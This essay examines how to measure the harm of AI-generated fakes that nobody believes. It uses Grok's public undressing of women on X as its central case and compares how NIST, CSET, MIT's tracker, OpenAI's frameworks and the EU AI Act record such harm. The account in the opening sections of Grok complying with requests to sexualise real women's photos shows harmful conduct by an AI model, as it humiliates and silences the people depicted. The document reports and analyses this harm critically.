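# Measuring the harm of synthetic content that nobody believes

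## How content that everyone knows is fake can do harm

With current AI tools, almost anyone can make a realistic image, video or recording of a real person. Such a fake can harm the person it shows even when nobody believes it is real. That person may suffer, lose standing with others or stop appearing in public. Much of the public worry about fakes concerns deception, such as a forged speech that voters take for real or a cloned voice that tricks someone into sending money. Counting how many people a fake has fooled will not measure the harm it does when nobody believes it.

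A case from the first days of 2026 left little room for deception. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself on the social media site X, in a red dress, in bed with her cat. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), notifications the next day showed her that other users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed Grok would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon spreading on the site. When she protested on X, many copycats asked for more explicit ones. She told Reuters that she wanted to hide and felt "shame for a body that is not even mine".

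All of this happened in public. Eight months earlier, Maiberg (2025) had described how it works in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*. A user replies to somebody's photograph with a request such as "remove her clothes", and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. Anyone who reads the thread sees the original, the instruction and the result, and can tell without detection software that Yukari never posed for the second picture.

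### Terms

Synthetic content means images, video, audio or text made or altered with AI. A sexual deepfake is a synthetic nude or sexual depiction of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. The pictures Grok made of Yukari count as sexual deepfakes even though they show her in a bikini, because the purpose of the requests was to undress her. Sexual deepfakes are one form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent.

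Disbelieved content is synthetic content whose audience knows, or has concluded, that it is fake. Whether content is disbelieved depends on its audience, so the same picture can be disbelieved in the thread where Grok posted it and believed in a group chat where somebody pastes it a week later. Harm without belief is harm that does not depend on anyone thinking the depicted event happened.

People easily confuse realistic images with believed ones, partly because some definitions of "deepfake" don't distinguish between them. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes deepfakes as content intended to appear authentic. That description fits a forged speech well but Yukari's case badly, because users who type their instructions in public are hardly trying to pass the result off as a photograph. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes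 at Face Value*, instead defines deepfakes by technique, as synthetic media that use deep learning to put someone's likeness into sound, images or video. This definition doesn't depend on what anybody intends or believes.

Lawmakers have begun to address sexual deepfakes even when viewers know they are fake. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The image must be one that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one, but it still counts as a forgery if a label or the setting shows that it is fake. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that make such material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*,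 requires a realistic depiction, an identifiable person and a lack of explicit consent, but does not require that anyone be fooled.

The opening findings of the U.S. Congress bill go further and state that labels do not mitigate the harm. That is probably too strong, since a label should reduce any harm that comes from people believing the image is real. If a label leaves the rest of the harm in place, that is enough to create the measurement problem.

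### Who believes what

"Everyone knows it is fake" is a claim about the beliefs of at least four parties: the maker, the person depicted, the people who know that person, and strangers.

People who make synthetic images nearly always know they are fake, because they typed the instruction, but they can still be wrong about what the images reveal. Julian Koplin and Neera Bhatia point out in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (The Conversation, 2026) that AI tools cannot show what a particular person looks like unclothed, although "nudify" apps exploit the fantasy that they can. A maker may therefore know that a picture is synthetic and still imagine that it shows the person's real body. A questionnaire whose only question is "is this image real?" would miss that mistake.

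*Zwischen Täuschung und Exposure* (2026), a re:publica conference talk by the researcher Alin Bernunzo, starts from the point that viewers may be deceived, but the people shown generally know that the content does not depict them or anything they did. They often cannot find out who has seen it or how those viewers interpreted it. Some do not know that the content exists, and so have no belief about it.

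It is harder to tell whether partners, relatives, colleagues and employers believe the content is real. They may know it is fake because they recognise the original photograph or trust the depicted person's denial. They may also half-believe it, or say out of kindness that they don't believe it. Their beliefs matter out of proportion to their number because they can end a relationship or withhold a job.

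Whether strangers can tell that an image is fake depends on where they see it. Those who read the original thread can see the request that produced it, but that request may not stay up. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied had disappeared from X within 90 minutes. A saved copy of the image can remain after the request that would have shown it was fake is gone.

### Three effects and how they come about

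Distress is psychological suffering, which researchers measure with symptom scales, reported impacts or interviews. Synthetic content can cause it directly. Someone who comes across a sexual picture with their own face on it, and knows that other people have seen it, feels exposed and humiliated. They have also learned that somebody wanted to do this to them and could do it again.

A fake image can distress the person it depicts without anyone holding a false belief. In a BBC interview carried by Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026), Samantha Smith, whose picture Grok users had altered, said that the image was not of her but looked and felt like her, and that it was as violating as if someone had posted a real one. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, spoke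 of a "hijacked" digital body. Grok posted its results automatically, so Dixon found many of them in the comments on her own page. An essay in The Jakarta Post (2026) adds that the motives behind such images are real even though the content is not, and that the person depicted is right to read the images as hostile. Such testimony shows that content known to be fake can cause distress, but not how common or severe that distress is.

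Reputational harm occurs when content leads others to judge or treat the person depicted worse, whether or not they believe it. Viewers who know that a degrading scene is invented still associate it with the person shown. When they later think about that person or make a decision about them, they recall the association and it affects their judgement.

Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues more generally that a video may leave psychological associations even when its audience does not accept it as true, and that these can do damage without becoming beliefs. The video need not be sexual. One of Harris's examples is a transparently edited video of Joe Biden (strictly speaking not a deepfake) that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 election. Ridicule can work in a similar way. Dixon told the news service Talker that, before the sexual pictures began, men were asking Grok to dye her hair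 or put her in clown makeup. Presumably nobody thought the results were real, but she took the requests as mockery and as "downplaying my authority".

Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* claims only that a fake may bias someone who knows it is fake. The victim's own account helps less with this effect than with any other, because the damage is in other people's judgements. Experiments with labelled deepfakes are needed to test whether the bias occurs and how large it is.

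A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or participation because they fear abuse. When people see that posting a photograph, or complaining that someone altered it, brings more altered images, they expect it to happen again. They then post less, turn down interviews or close their accounts. That expectation was reasonable in the Grok cases. Yukari's protest led to requests for more explicit pictures, and Smith's post about her altered image led other users to ask Grok for more of her.

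The chilling effect can also reach people whom nobody has depicted. In Hybrid's *Non-contact sexual offences*, a young journalist describes learning about the Grok images and feeling a new fear that it could happen to her too. Such fear becomes a chilling effect only when someone gives something up because of it. Someone in her position may overestimate the danger, and that mistaken belief would then contribute to the harm, but she need not believe that any of the pictures are genuine.

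### Where fraud and false news differ

Suppose a swindler clones a young woman's voice and calls her father to ask for money. He pays only if he believes his daughter is speaking. Similarly, a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe misleads voters only if some of them think the bribe took place. Kirkpatrick distinguishes such harms to knowledge from psychological and reputational ones, and counts among them the doubt that fakes cast on genuine recordings. That doubt also does harm by affecting what people believe.

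Mahr (2026) writes in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that the primary victim of ordinary deception may be the viewer who is fooled, whereas the primary victim of a sexual deepfake is the person in the picture.

This matters for anyone who reaches for a standard test of deception. Such a test might ask viewers, before and after they see an item, how likely it is on a scale from 0 to 100 that the depicted event happened. The average difference is the belief-change score. Readers of the Yukari thread would presumably start near 0 and finish near 0, so the score would be about zero. For the cloned voice, a zero would be good news. For the thread, it says very little about the harm. Write the total harm, very roughly, as

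H = f(b) + g

where b is the change in belief, f(b) is the harm that works through belief, and g is all the rest. If b is zero then f(b) is zero, and g can be any size. The formula is crude, because the two parts can feed each other, but it shows what the score leaves out.

The test also surveys people who could not report most of the harm. The depicted person, who feels the distress, is not in the sample, and chilling effects can occur in people who have never seen the picture. Reputational harm does involve viewers, but asking them whether an event took place will not reveal that they now think less of someone. Even when harm depends on belief, an average can mislead. If two viewers in a hundred go from 0 to 100 and the others do not move, the average rises by only two points, but the harm could be serious if one of the two is the depicted person's employer.

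### Mixed cases and the order of work

Many real cases combine the two routes. In 2018 somebody circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspokenness. Mahr writes that few people believed it, but that it still set off a torrent of sexualised abuse and rape threats. The case is good evidence that abuse on this scale can happen without widespread deception, but weaker evidence that belief played no part, because Mahr does not say how many people believed the video. Some of the people who sent threats may have thought it was genuine, and others may not have cared whether it was.

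Extortion can cause harm through belief, without it, or both. A threat to send a fake nude to someone's parents can work because the victim expects the parents to believe it or because the victim cannot bear for them to see it, and the victim may not know which fear is stronger. Having to explain a picture to an employer is also a mixed case, since part of the burden is the risk of not being believed and part is having the conversation. Researchers who want to isolate harm without belief therefore have to ask about belief separately for each party, because they cannot infer it from the type of content.

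This largely determines the order of work. It makes sense to look first at what existing tests of AI misuse and lists of AI harms already record, and then to settle which effects count as harm, because a distress scale will register a politician's irritation at fair satire as readily as a victim's humiliation. The next step is to check what the audience believed. Images and the people in them need separate counts, since a thousand images may all show the same person. Measurements of distress, reputational damage and chilling effects come after these steps, because they need a known population to refer to. Combining the measurements comes last and takes some care, because a simple total could count the same person twice. For example, a woman who closes her account after an attack may appear as socially withdrawn in the distress figures and as silenced in the chilling figures.

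## What AI misuse tests and harm taxonomies record

Researchers, companies and regulators already have instruments that might pick up a case like Yukari's. Misuse evaluations test how far an AI system helps a user do harm, harm taxonomies list categories for classifying AI risks or incidents, and a few laws set thresholds above which a company must report an incident. Experiments on viewers deal mostly with deception, as did the persuasion risk that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to track. The taxonomies are mostly broader, and several explicitly include degrading or sexual fakes, whether or not anybody believes them. However, they are weak at recording how much harm the images did.

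### Persuasion tests

A persuasion test works like the belief-change score, with one rating before the material and one after, except that participants may rate a statement or a person instead of an event. It also needs a control group that rates twice without seeing the material, because answers drift for all sorts of reasons. The effect is

E = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the exposed group's average ratings before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of what deepfakes do to viewers, and one of them has roughly this form. Its participants judged twice whether a news article was real or fake, and the experimental group watched a deepfake in between.

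For a disbelieved fake, the result depends on what participants rate. In an invented example, the fake is a clearly labelled nude of a town councillor. If participants rate how likely it is that she posed for it, ratings in both groups stay near zero, and so does E. If the same participants instead rate how favourably they see her, on a scale from 0 to 100, the exposed group might drop from 62 to 57 and the control group from 62 to 61, which makes E −4. A before-and-after design can therefore detect some harm even when nobody believes the fake, if participants rate the woman as well as the event.

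Researchers have seldom asked whether synthetic content does harm when viewers don't believe it. The studies in the review mostly measured how credible or accurate viewers found a video, whether they would share it, and whether they later remembered things that never happened. One exception is an experiment by Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, in which viewers thought worse of a politician after watching a deepfake of that politician, even though they did not rate the video as credible. Measuring only belief would have missed this effect, although a low average rating does not prove that every viewer disbelieved the video.

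Ching and colleagues mention that fake revenge pornography can damage a reputation even after people have identified it as fake. But only one of the 22 studies they reviewed questioned the people depicted about how the content affected them, and that content was flattering. Wu, Ma and Zhang showed young women a video of their own face on a celebrity's body, which the women can hardly have mistaken for a real recording, and then measured their body image and self-esteem. The women became more satisfied with their looks. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse the same experiment with a humiliating video. None of the 22 studies followed up with participants, so even a correct finding of no effect would apply only to the minutes after viewing.

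### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. In the first version, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the definition of the highest level of persuasion risk, which required a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief". A tool that makes fake nude images of classmates would have scored at the bottom of that scale because it doesn't convince anyone of anything.

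OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The second version covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and chose to handle them through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting away from treating persuasion as a core risk, and Mowshowitz was not convinced by the company's reasoning.

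Removing the old category made little difference for disbelieved content, which it would not have covered. The severity floor matters more, because anyone who wanted sexual deepfakes on the list would have to make a plausible case for casualties or economic losses on that scale, and a count of distressed people cannot be converted into either. Another of the five criteria requires a harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. Whether sexual deepfakes meet this criterion is arguable. The fake video of Rana Ayyub dates from 2018, but the criterion also covers scale and cost, and nobody in 2018 could produce thousands of such images for free.

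The framework is only part of OpenAI's safety work, and OpenAI notes that its other work covers many harms below the framework's bar. But the framework is where a bad test result can hold up a release, and neither its tracked categories nor its research categories include sexual content or the use of a real person's likeness.

OpenAI has since brought back a version of its persuasion category for legal reasons. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). One of the framework's four risks is "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but it calls its approach to this one exploratory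 and relies mainly on monitoring after release. The category is again about what an audience can be led to do, so a sexual deepfake that persuades nobody still has no obvious place in it.

### A list that names the harm

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes much closer. Its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI companion to its 2023 general framework, lists twelve risks. The eleventh, "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", covers imagery "which can cause harm", including synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults. Under the same heading, NIST lists psychological and emotional harm, worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts.

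None of this requires anyone to believe the content. NIST has a separate category, "Information Integrity", for false and misleading content, and an openly fake nude would fall under the eleventh risk even if it misled nobody. The word "degrading" might even cover the clown makeup that men asked Grok to put on Daisy Dixon, although NIST's examples are all sexual.

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are, but leaves each organisation to work out both. Several of the actions it suggests for this category would not help much with content that nobody believes. One is to list deepfakes, including intimate ones, among possible harms, rank them, and determine how well "provenance solutions" (watermarks and similar records of where a file came from) address them. These records help viewers recognise that an image is synthetic, but viewers who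 disbelieve the image already know that.

Another suggested action is to assess effects on health and wellbeing, but only for workers who come across sexual or violent material while training and maintaining a system, not for the person in the picture. An organisation that took NIST seriously would probably record this gap under a different item, which is to document risks it cannot measure quantitatively and explain why it cannot.

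The problem extends beyond NIST's document. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) states that much of the literature on AI risks "often fails to address who is affected". This omission is serious for synthetic images of real people, because a list that mentions only "users" or "the public" does not account for a depicted person who never used the system and may never see the result.

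### Incident databases

An incident database records events that have already happened, so its entries involve particular people. Volunteers run the AI Incident Database, which gathers mostly news reports, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built a taxonomy for classifying them. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which explains CSET's approach, defines tangible harm as "observable, verifiable, and definitive", such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, which includes psychological harm and damage to reputation, is harm that an outsider generally cannot observe directly. The paper gives deepfake pornography as an example of intangible harm and counts it as an AI harm even though the software did what its user wanted.

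So the general framework handles the case well, but the version CSET applied to the database handles it much less well because it records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that psychological harm is missing and suggest a later edition might add it. They also left severity and spread for later.

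They had some reason for caution, because CSET's annotators agreed fairly well about tangible harm but much less well about intangible harm. In one incident they discussed, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might call that a mere inconvenience, while others might say the referee suffered emotional distress. If annotators had filled in a psychological-harm field from press reports, many of the entries could easily have been guesses.

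Leaving the field out also has a drawback, which shows in the AI Incident Database's published definitions of the remaining fields. Deepfakes appear under "detrimental content", together with insults, scam emails and misinformation. According to the definition, such content "in itself is often not harmful" but can lead to injury, damage or loss. This treats the picture as a hazard and only what follows from it as harm, so Yukari's shame at the picture itself would not be recorded. The number of people injured "cannot be greater than zero" unless the harm is to physical health or safety, though an injury can be as minor as a scraped elbow. A sexual deepfake therefore adds nothing to the injury count unless somebody was also physically hurt.

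One assumption in the scheme is about belief. According to the notes for annotators in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, people expect less truth from entertainment, "making detrimental content less likely". This assumption is sensible for misinformation but misleading for mockery and sexual humiliation, because people who make such images can easily present them as entertainment.

CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, according to its notes on the project. The wave of Grok images came eighteen months later. A successor, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, has fixed part of CSET's scheme. It uses a language model to read the reports behind each incident and rate its severity in 13 categories, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. MIT's earlier scale had ten categories, taken from CSET's work. The current one adds psychological harm, epistemic harm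 (harm to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

This is the first of these instruments that both records distress and tries to rate its severity. When the tool was new, Time reported that its developers had not yet fully validated it. MIT now says the model agrees with an expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. That is a reasonable standard for reading documents, but it doesn't make the documents a good source on someone's state of mind. Two experts who read the same short news story can agree with each other and both be wrong about how the girl in it felt.

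The tracker's lowest level, Negligible, covers both incidents with slight harm of a given type and incidents for which nobody reported any. If a school keeps a pupil's reaction out of the press, as it probably should, the incident can get the same psychological harm score as one that upset no one.

The number of entries in an incident database is no better guide to the amount of harm. MIT attributes about half of recent reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video, but these include scams as well as sexual images. The database also depends on what people choose to submit. In a separate exercise, MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030. The resulting figures for magnitude are forecasts by people who have not measured it either.

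### Reporting thresholds

Laws that require companies to report incidents need a yes-or-no test for which incidents count. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or "serious harm to a person's health", serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

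The definition does not name mental harm. Diagnosed depression is presumably harm to health, but someone would still have to decide whether it was serious. Shame or fear of going to school probably would not qualify. The fundamental-rights outcome seems more likely to cover these harms, because privacy and dignity are fundamental rights in the EU and that part of the definition omits the word "serious". But it is hard to apply. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and translate the answers into signs that a developer can observe.

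Causation should be simpler to establish. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025), an incident causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, and indirect effects count. Bullying with a generated image should meet this test, even if the bully might otherwise have found another way to be cruel. But it may not count as an "incident". The Commission's examples are all faults: misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A nudify app that does what its user asks has no fault of this kind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition the Commission quotes in a footnote, avoids the problem by counting harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system.

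The OECD's list of harms begins with injury and harm to health. Its table of terms, reprinted in the newsletter The A.I. Ethicist, cites a product-safety standard that grades physical injuries as slight, moderate or severe, but no product-safety standard grades humiliation.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the duty to report serious incidents falls only on providers of high-risk AI systems. An ordinary image generator would probably not fit that legal category. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty. The code of practice for that duty specifies four high-risk domains, which Gomez and colleagues list as weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. California's law on frontier models instead sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or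 seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. People humiliated by synthetic content would not count toward the 50 unless a regulator read "serious injury" to include mental injury.

Gomez and colleagues tested such rules on ten incidents, including the mass production of sexual images with Grok. In their own framework of eight criteria, an incident normally calls for an international response only if it reaches Level 4 of 5 on a severity scale and has effects across borders. They judged that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity. But their framework, unlike California's law, lets assessors group incidents with a common cause, and the images qualified as a group.

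It is not entirely clear how, because they also report that the Grok case never reached Level 4 in any one category when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions. It scored 3 in several. Distress and violated dignity, they found, "do not map onto existing severity descriptors". If the scale goes by the worst single category, then

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

and an incident with a 3 in six categories stays at 3, while one with a single 4 passes. Adding the levels up would not help, since nothing guarantees that two 3s are as bad as a 6 or that a 6 means anything. The case seems to have passed on the assessors' judgement of the whole, which was probably sound, but their scale contains no rule for making that judgement.

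Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring ongoing harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. A platform could do the same with the weekly number of sexual deepfakes, once everyone agreed on what to count. This would detect a surge like the one on X, but someone would have to specify a normal level, which is harder to defend for sexual images of children than for card fraud.

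### One incident under four schemes

Suppose a 15-year-old boy uses an app to make nude pictures of a girl in his class and posts them in the class chat with the caption "made with AI". Everyone in the chat understands that they are fake. The girl stays away from school for two weeks and starts seeing a counsellor, at no cost to her parents. A local newspaper reports the case and mentions her absence. The table shows what each scheme would probably record.

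| Scheme | Where the case goes | Entry for her distress | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI risks | "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" | Listed as a possible consequence | None |
| CSET's taxonomy for the AI Incident Database | Detrimental content, with a minor involved | No field | 0 people injured |
| MIT's tracker | Psychological harm; child sexual exploitation and abuse | Yes, as far as the newspaper describes it | One of five levels in each category |
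| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably nowhere, since the app is unlikely to be high-risk and did not malfunction | Only if it amounts to serious harm to health | Reportable or not |

All but the last have a place for the case, and those three don't require anyone to believe the pictures. But small changes to the story have odd effects. If the parents had to pay the counsellor, CSET's annotators could record a financial loss, which counts as tangible, and the case would move into the better-documented half of their scheme even though the girl felt no worse. If the boy had made pictures of ten girls, the number injured would still be zero. MIT's language model might or might not assign a higher level, depending on how the newspaper reported the case.

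If the pictures had no caption and half the class believed they were real, the girl's position would arguably be worse, because she would have to deny that they were real as well as endure them. An organisation using NIST's list might add "Information Integrity", and MIT's tracker might register some epistemic harm. CSET's annotators would still fill in the same fields with the same values, because misinformation and deepfakes share a category and no field records what the audience believed. A researcher therefore could not use CSET's coded data to find every case in which content did harm without being believed, and would have to check the original news reports, which might not say whether anyone believed it.

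## Deciding which effects count as harm

Anyone measuring the harm of content that nobody believes must first decide which effects count as harm. A woman's humiliation at a fake nude of herself clearly counts, and a senator's annoyance at a rude cartoon probably doesn't. Philosophers and courts have argued a good deal about the cases in between. They often talk past each other because some ask whether the content left anybody worse off, others whether its maker wronged anybody, and others only whether it offended people.

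### Harm, wrong and offence

Something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In symbols,

h = w₀ − w₁

where w₀ is how well the person would have fared without the content and w₁ is how they fared with it. Harm therefore comes in amounts, at least in principle. A wrong is a breach of something owed to a person, and is closer to a yes-or-no matter.

Harm and wrong can occur separately. In Kirkpatrick's example, a trespasser who damages nothing leaves the owner no worse off, but the owner still has a complaint. Someone who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off, but nobody has wronged them. Offence is disgust or indignation at something that leaves a person's life much as it was. No natural boundary separates strong offence from mild distress, so a researcher has to set one, preferably before seeing the data.

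### What the main accounts would have a researcher count

The most common view, which Kirkpatrick calls the Harm-Based Account, is that deepfakes are wrong when they cause or constitute harm. A researcher who accepts it would count distress, lost work and damaged reputations, and could ignore a clearly marked fake that a teacher makes to show a class how the technology works. This account is the easiest to quantify, but its critics think it misses people whom a deepfake wrongs without making them worse off.

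*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) bases its objection on consent rather than harm. Agreeing to sex is not agreeing to be recorded, so sexual images need separate consent. Benn then argues that a picture can be "of us" either because we are identifiable in it or because it has a material connection to us, having begun as a photograph of us. Both connections can survive editing, and Benn doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between photographs and doctored images, since Victorian portrait studios already slimmed their sitters' waists. If either connection holds and the result is pornography, making it without consent wrongs the person.

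On this view, a researcher would count everyone whose face or photograph was used in a sexual image without their agreement, whether or not they suffered. This would include people whom a survey of victims would probably miss. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) points out that when Reddit users put actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers, the performers had not consented either. A face-swapped video can therefore wrong two people, including a performer whom nobody may recognise. The difficulty is deciding how strong the link between a person and an image must be before their consent is required. Benn accepts that a single pixel of somebody's skin colour is perhaps too weak a link, and leaves the exact line to others.

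Benn also treats an image as pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. A bikini photograph on a hard-core website can qualify. The bikini pictures that Grok made of Julie Yukari arguably can too, though a definition based on nudity would exclude them.

Kirkpatrick's own account is wider still. On this account, people have an interest in authority over their faces and voices, and a deepfake violates that interest by using them in a performance the person never gave. Suppose A owes B £50, and B forges A's signature on a cheque for that sum. A loses only what A already owed, but B has still usurped A's authority to pay. Watermarking a deepfake doesn't remove the violation, just as a forged cheque is still forged if the bank spots it.

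A researcher who followed this would count every unauthorised simulation, sexual or not, seen or unseen. The count would include both the images of Daisy Dixon in clown makeup that men asked Grok to make and a friendly birthday video made without asking. The total could be enormous, and the researcher would learn little from it about how badly anyone fared. Kirkpatrick also concedes that some readers won't share the intuition that private deepfakes are wrong, and that the argument with them ends in a stalemate.

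According to Kirkpatrick's summary, Adrienne de Ruiter argues that people have a right to digital self-representation, which deepfakes violate when they present people in ways that disregard their will and go against their sense of self. Annotators cannot tell from a picture whether it violates this right. Somebody has to ask the person in it, and two people might answer differently about almost identical images.

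Other writers focus on power. Carl Öhman argues that even a private sexual deepfake gets its moral significance from a wider system of gender inequality. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man would also have a complaint if somebody made a sexual deepfake of him. Kirkpatrick seems right that the man would be wronged, but that doesn't settle how much harm such deepfakes do or who bears it. Mahr uses the term "visual coercion" for images meant to humiliate or punish a woman rather than to convince viewers. One of Mahr's examples is DeepNude, an app trained only on images of female bodies, so that it could realistically undress women but not men.

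Researchers can record the sex of makers and targets, the target's public role, any sign of retaliation, and any threats that arrived with the image. It is much harder to measure what Mahr calls symbolic violence, which reinforces the subordination of women as a group, because no one can identify how much a single image contributes to it.

Rini and Cohen describe an effect that is unusually easy to count. They retell a legend, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson spread a rumour about an opponent having sex with pigs. Johnson supposedly knew that nobody would believe it but wanted to make the man deny it. In their updated version, somebody makes a deepfake of the act. Most people realise it is probably fake, but comedians joke about it and opponents come to rallies in pig costumes until the politician calls a press conference. Rini and Cohen call being illegitimately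 compelled to speak an illocutionary harm, and they hold that it occurs even if everyone accepts the denial immediately.

Researchers could count denials, interviews dominated by the fake, and staff hours. They would still have to decide which of these were illegitimate, since politicians often have to make statements they would rather not make.

### A person who never finds out

The accounts disagree most clearly about a case of Öhman's. Someone makes a sexual deepfake from public photographs, using technology that guarantees the depicted person will never learn of it and nobody else will ever see it. The case rules out distress, damage to reputation and silencing, so h is zero. Benn and Kirkpatrick would still find a wrong. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick quotes, don't think the act is obviously wrong. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, would not make creators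 liable for images they keep for their own use, but would make them strictly liable if the images got out, and sees good reasons for liability if the depicted person learns of them.

Real files come with no such guarantee. If the chance that a hidden image gets out is p, and the harm would then be h, its expected harm is

E = p × h

If, hypothetically, 2% of hidden images leak in a year, then 1,000 such images, each of a different person, will expose 20 people on average. This is an estimate of risk, and researchers should not add it to harm that has already happened. Colleagues may also have seen an image and begun to treat a person differently because of it, which can damage her reputation without distressing her if she doesn't know the image exists. Researchers who find such an image face an ethical problem, because telling her about it may cause the distress they are trying to measure.

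Interactive imitations complicate this further. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, uses *Star Trek* episodes to examine simulated people who answer back. In one storyline, an engineer, Geordi La Forge, becomes attached to a simulation of Leah Brahms, a colleague he has never met. He has always known that the copy is artificial, but when the real Brahms arrives, he approaches her with expectations he formed with the copy. The case is fictional, but the mechanism is plausible, and a survey that asks only about pictures would not detect it.

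### People who do not exist

An invented adult in a sexual image has no feelings or reputation to damage. Keren-Paz concludes that tort law, which compensates particular victims, should not cover such images unless people reasonably take the figure to be a real person. A lookalike can have a claim even if the maker had never heard of her. For researchers, therefore, identifiability depends on who recognises somebody in the picture, and the maker's intention is not decisive.

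AI-made child sexual abuse material is the hardest version of this case. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject the idea that such material is harmless when it shows no real child, and also the suggestion that it might reduce abuse by serving as a substitute. They list seven categories of known and potential harm, which differ in whom they affect and how:

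- Some concern identifiable children: images that depict them, blackmail and grooming with such images, and pupils who make images of classmates.
- Others concern children who appear in no image, because the material might make abuse seem normal, draw new people into offending, or feed a market.
- One falls on investigators, who must work out whether a picture shows a real child in need of rescue.

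The last of these is serious, but it arises because people can't tell what is real, so it is not harm without belief. The claim that the material leads people to offend does not depend on false belief, but it is a causal claim about viewers' later behaviour and needs its own evidence. Keren-Paz calls the empirical link contested. Still, Keren-Paz reports that Britain and the United States criminalise making and sharing even non-photographic images of this kind.

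"Wholly synthetic" can also be a misleading description. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that LAION-5B, a widely used set of training images, contained links to real abuse material, and that early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some of it. A survivor might reasonably feel that a new image exploits her again even if nobody could identify her in it. On Benn's account, her claim would depend on how much of the original connection survives, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on billions of pictures. A measure of harm to depicted people should exclude images with no identifiable child, and a separate account should cover the effects of those images on other children. Excluding them from the first measure has no bearing on whether they should be legal.

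### Imitations of the dead

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with a social feed. It required permission to imitate living people but allowed historical figures. Users soon made mocking videos of the dead. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. The videos carried a watermark, and nobody could have thought that King was making new recordings.

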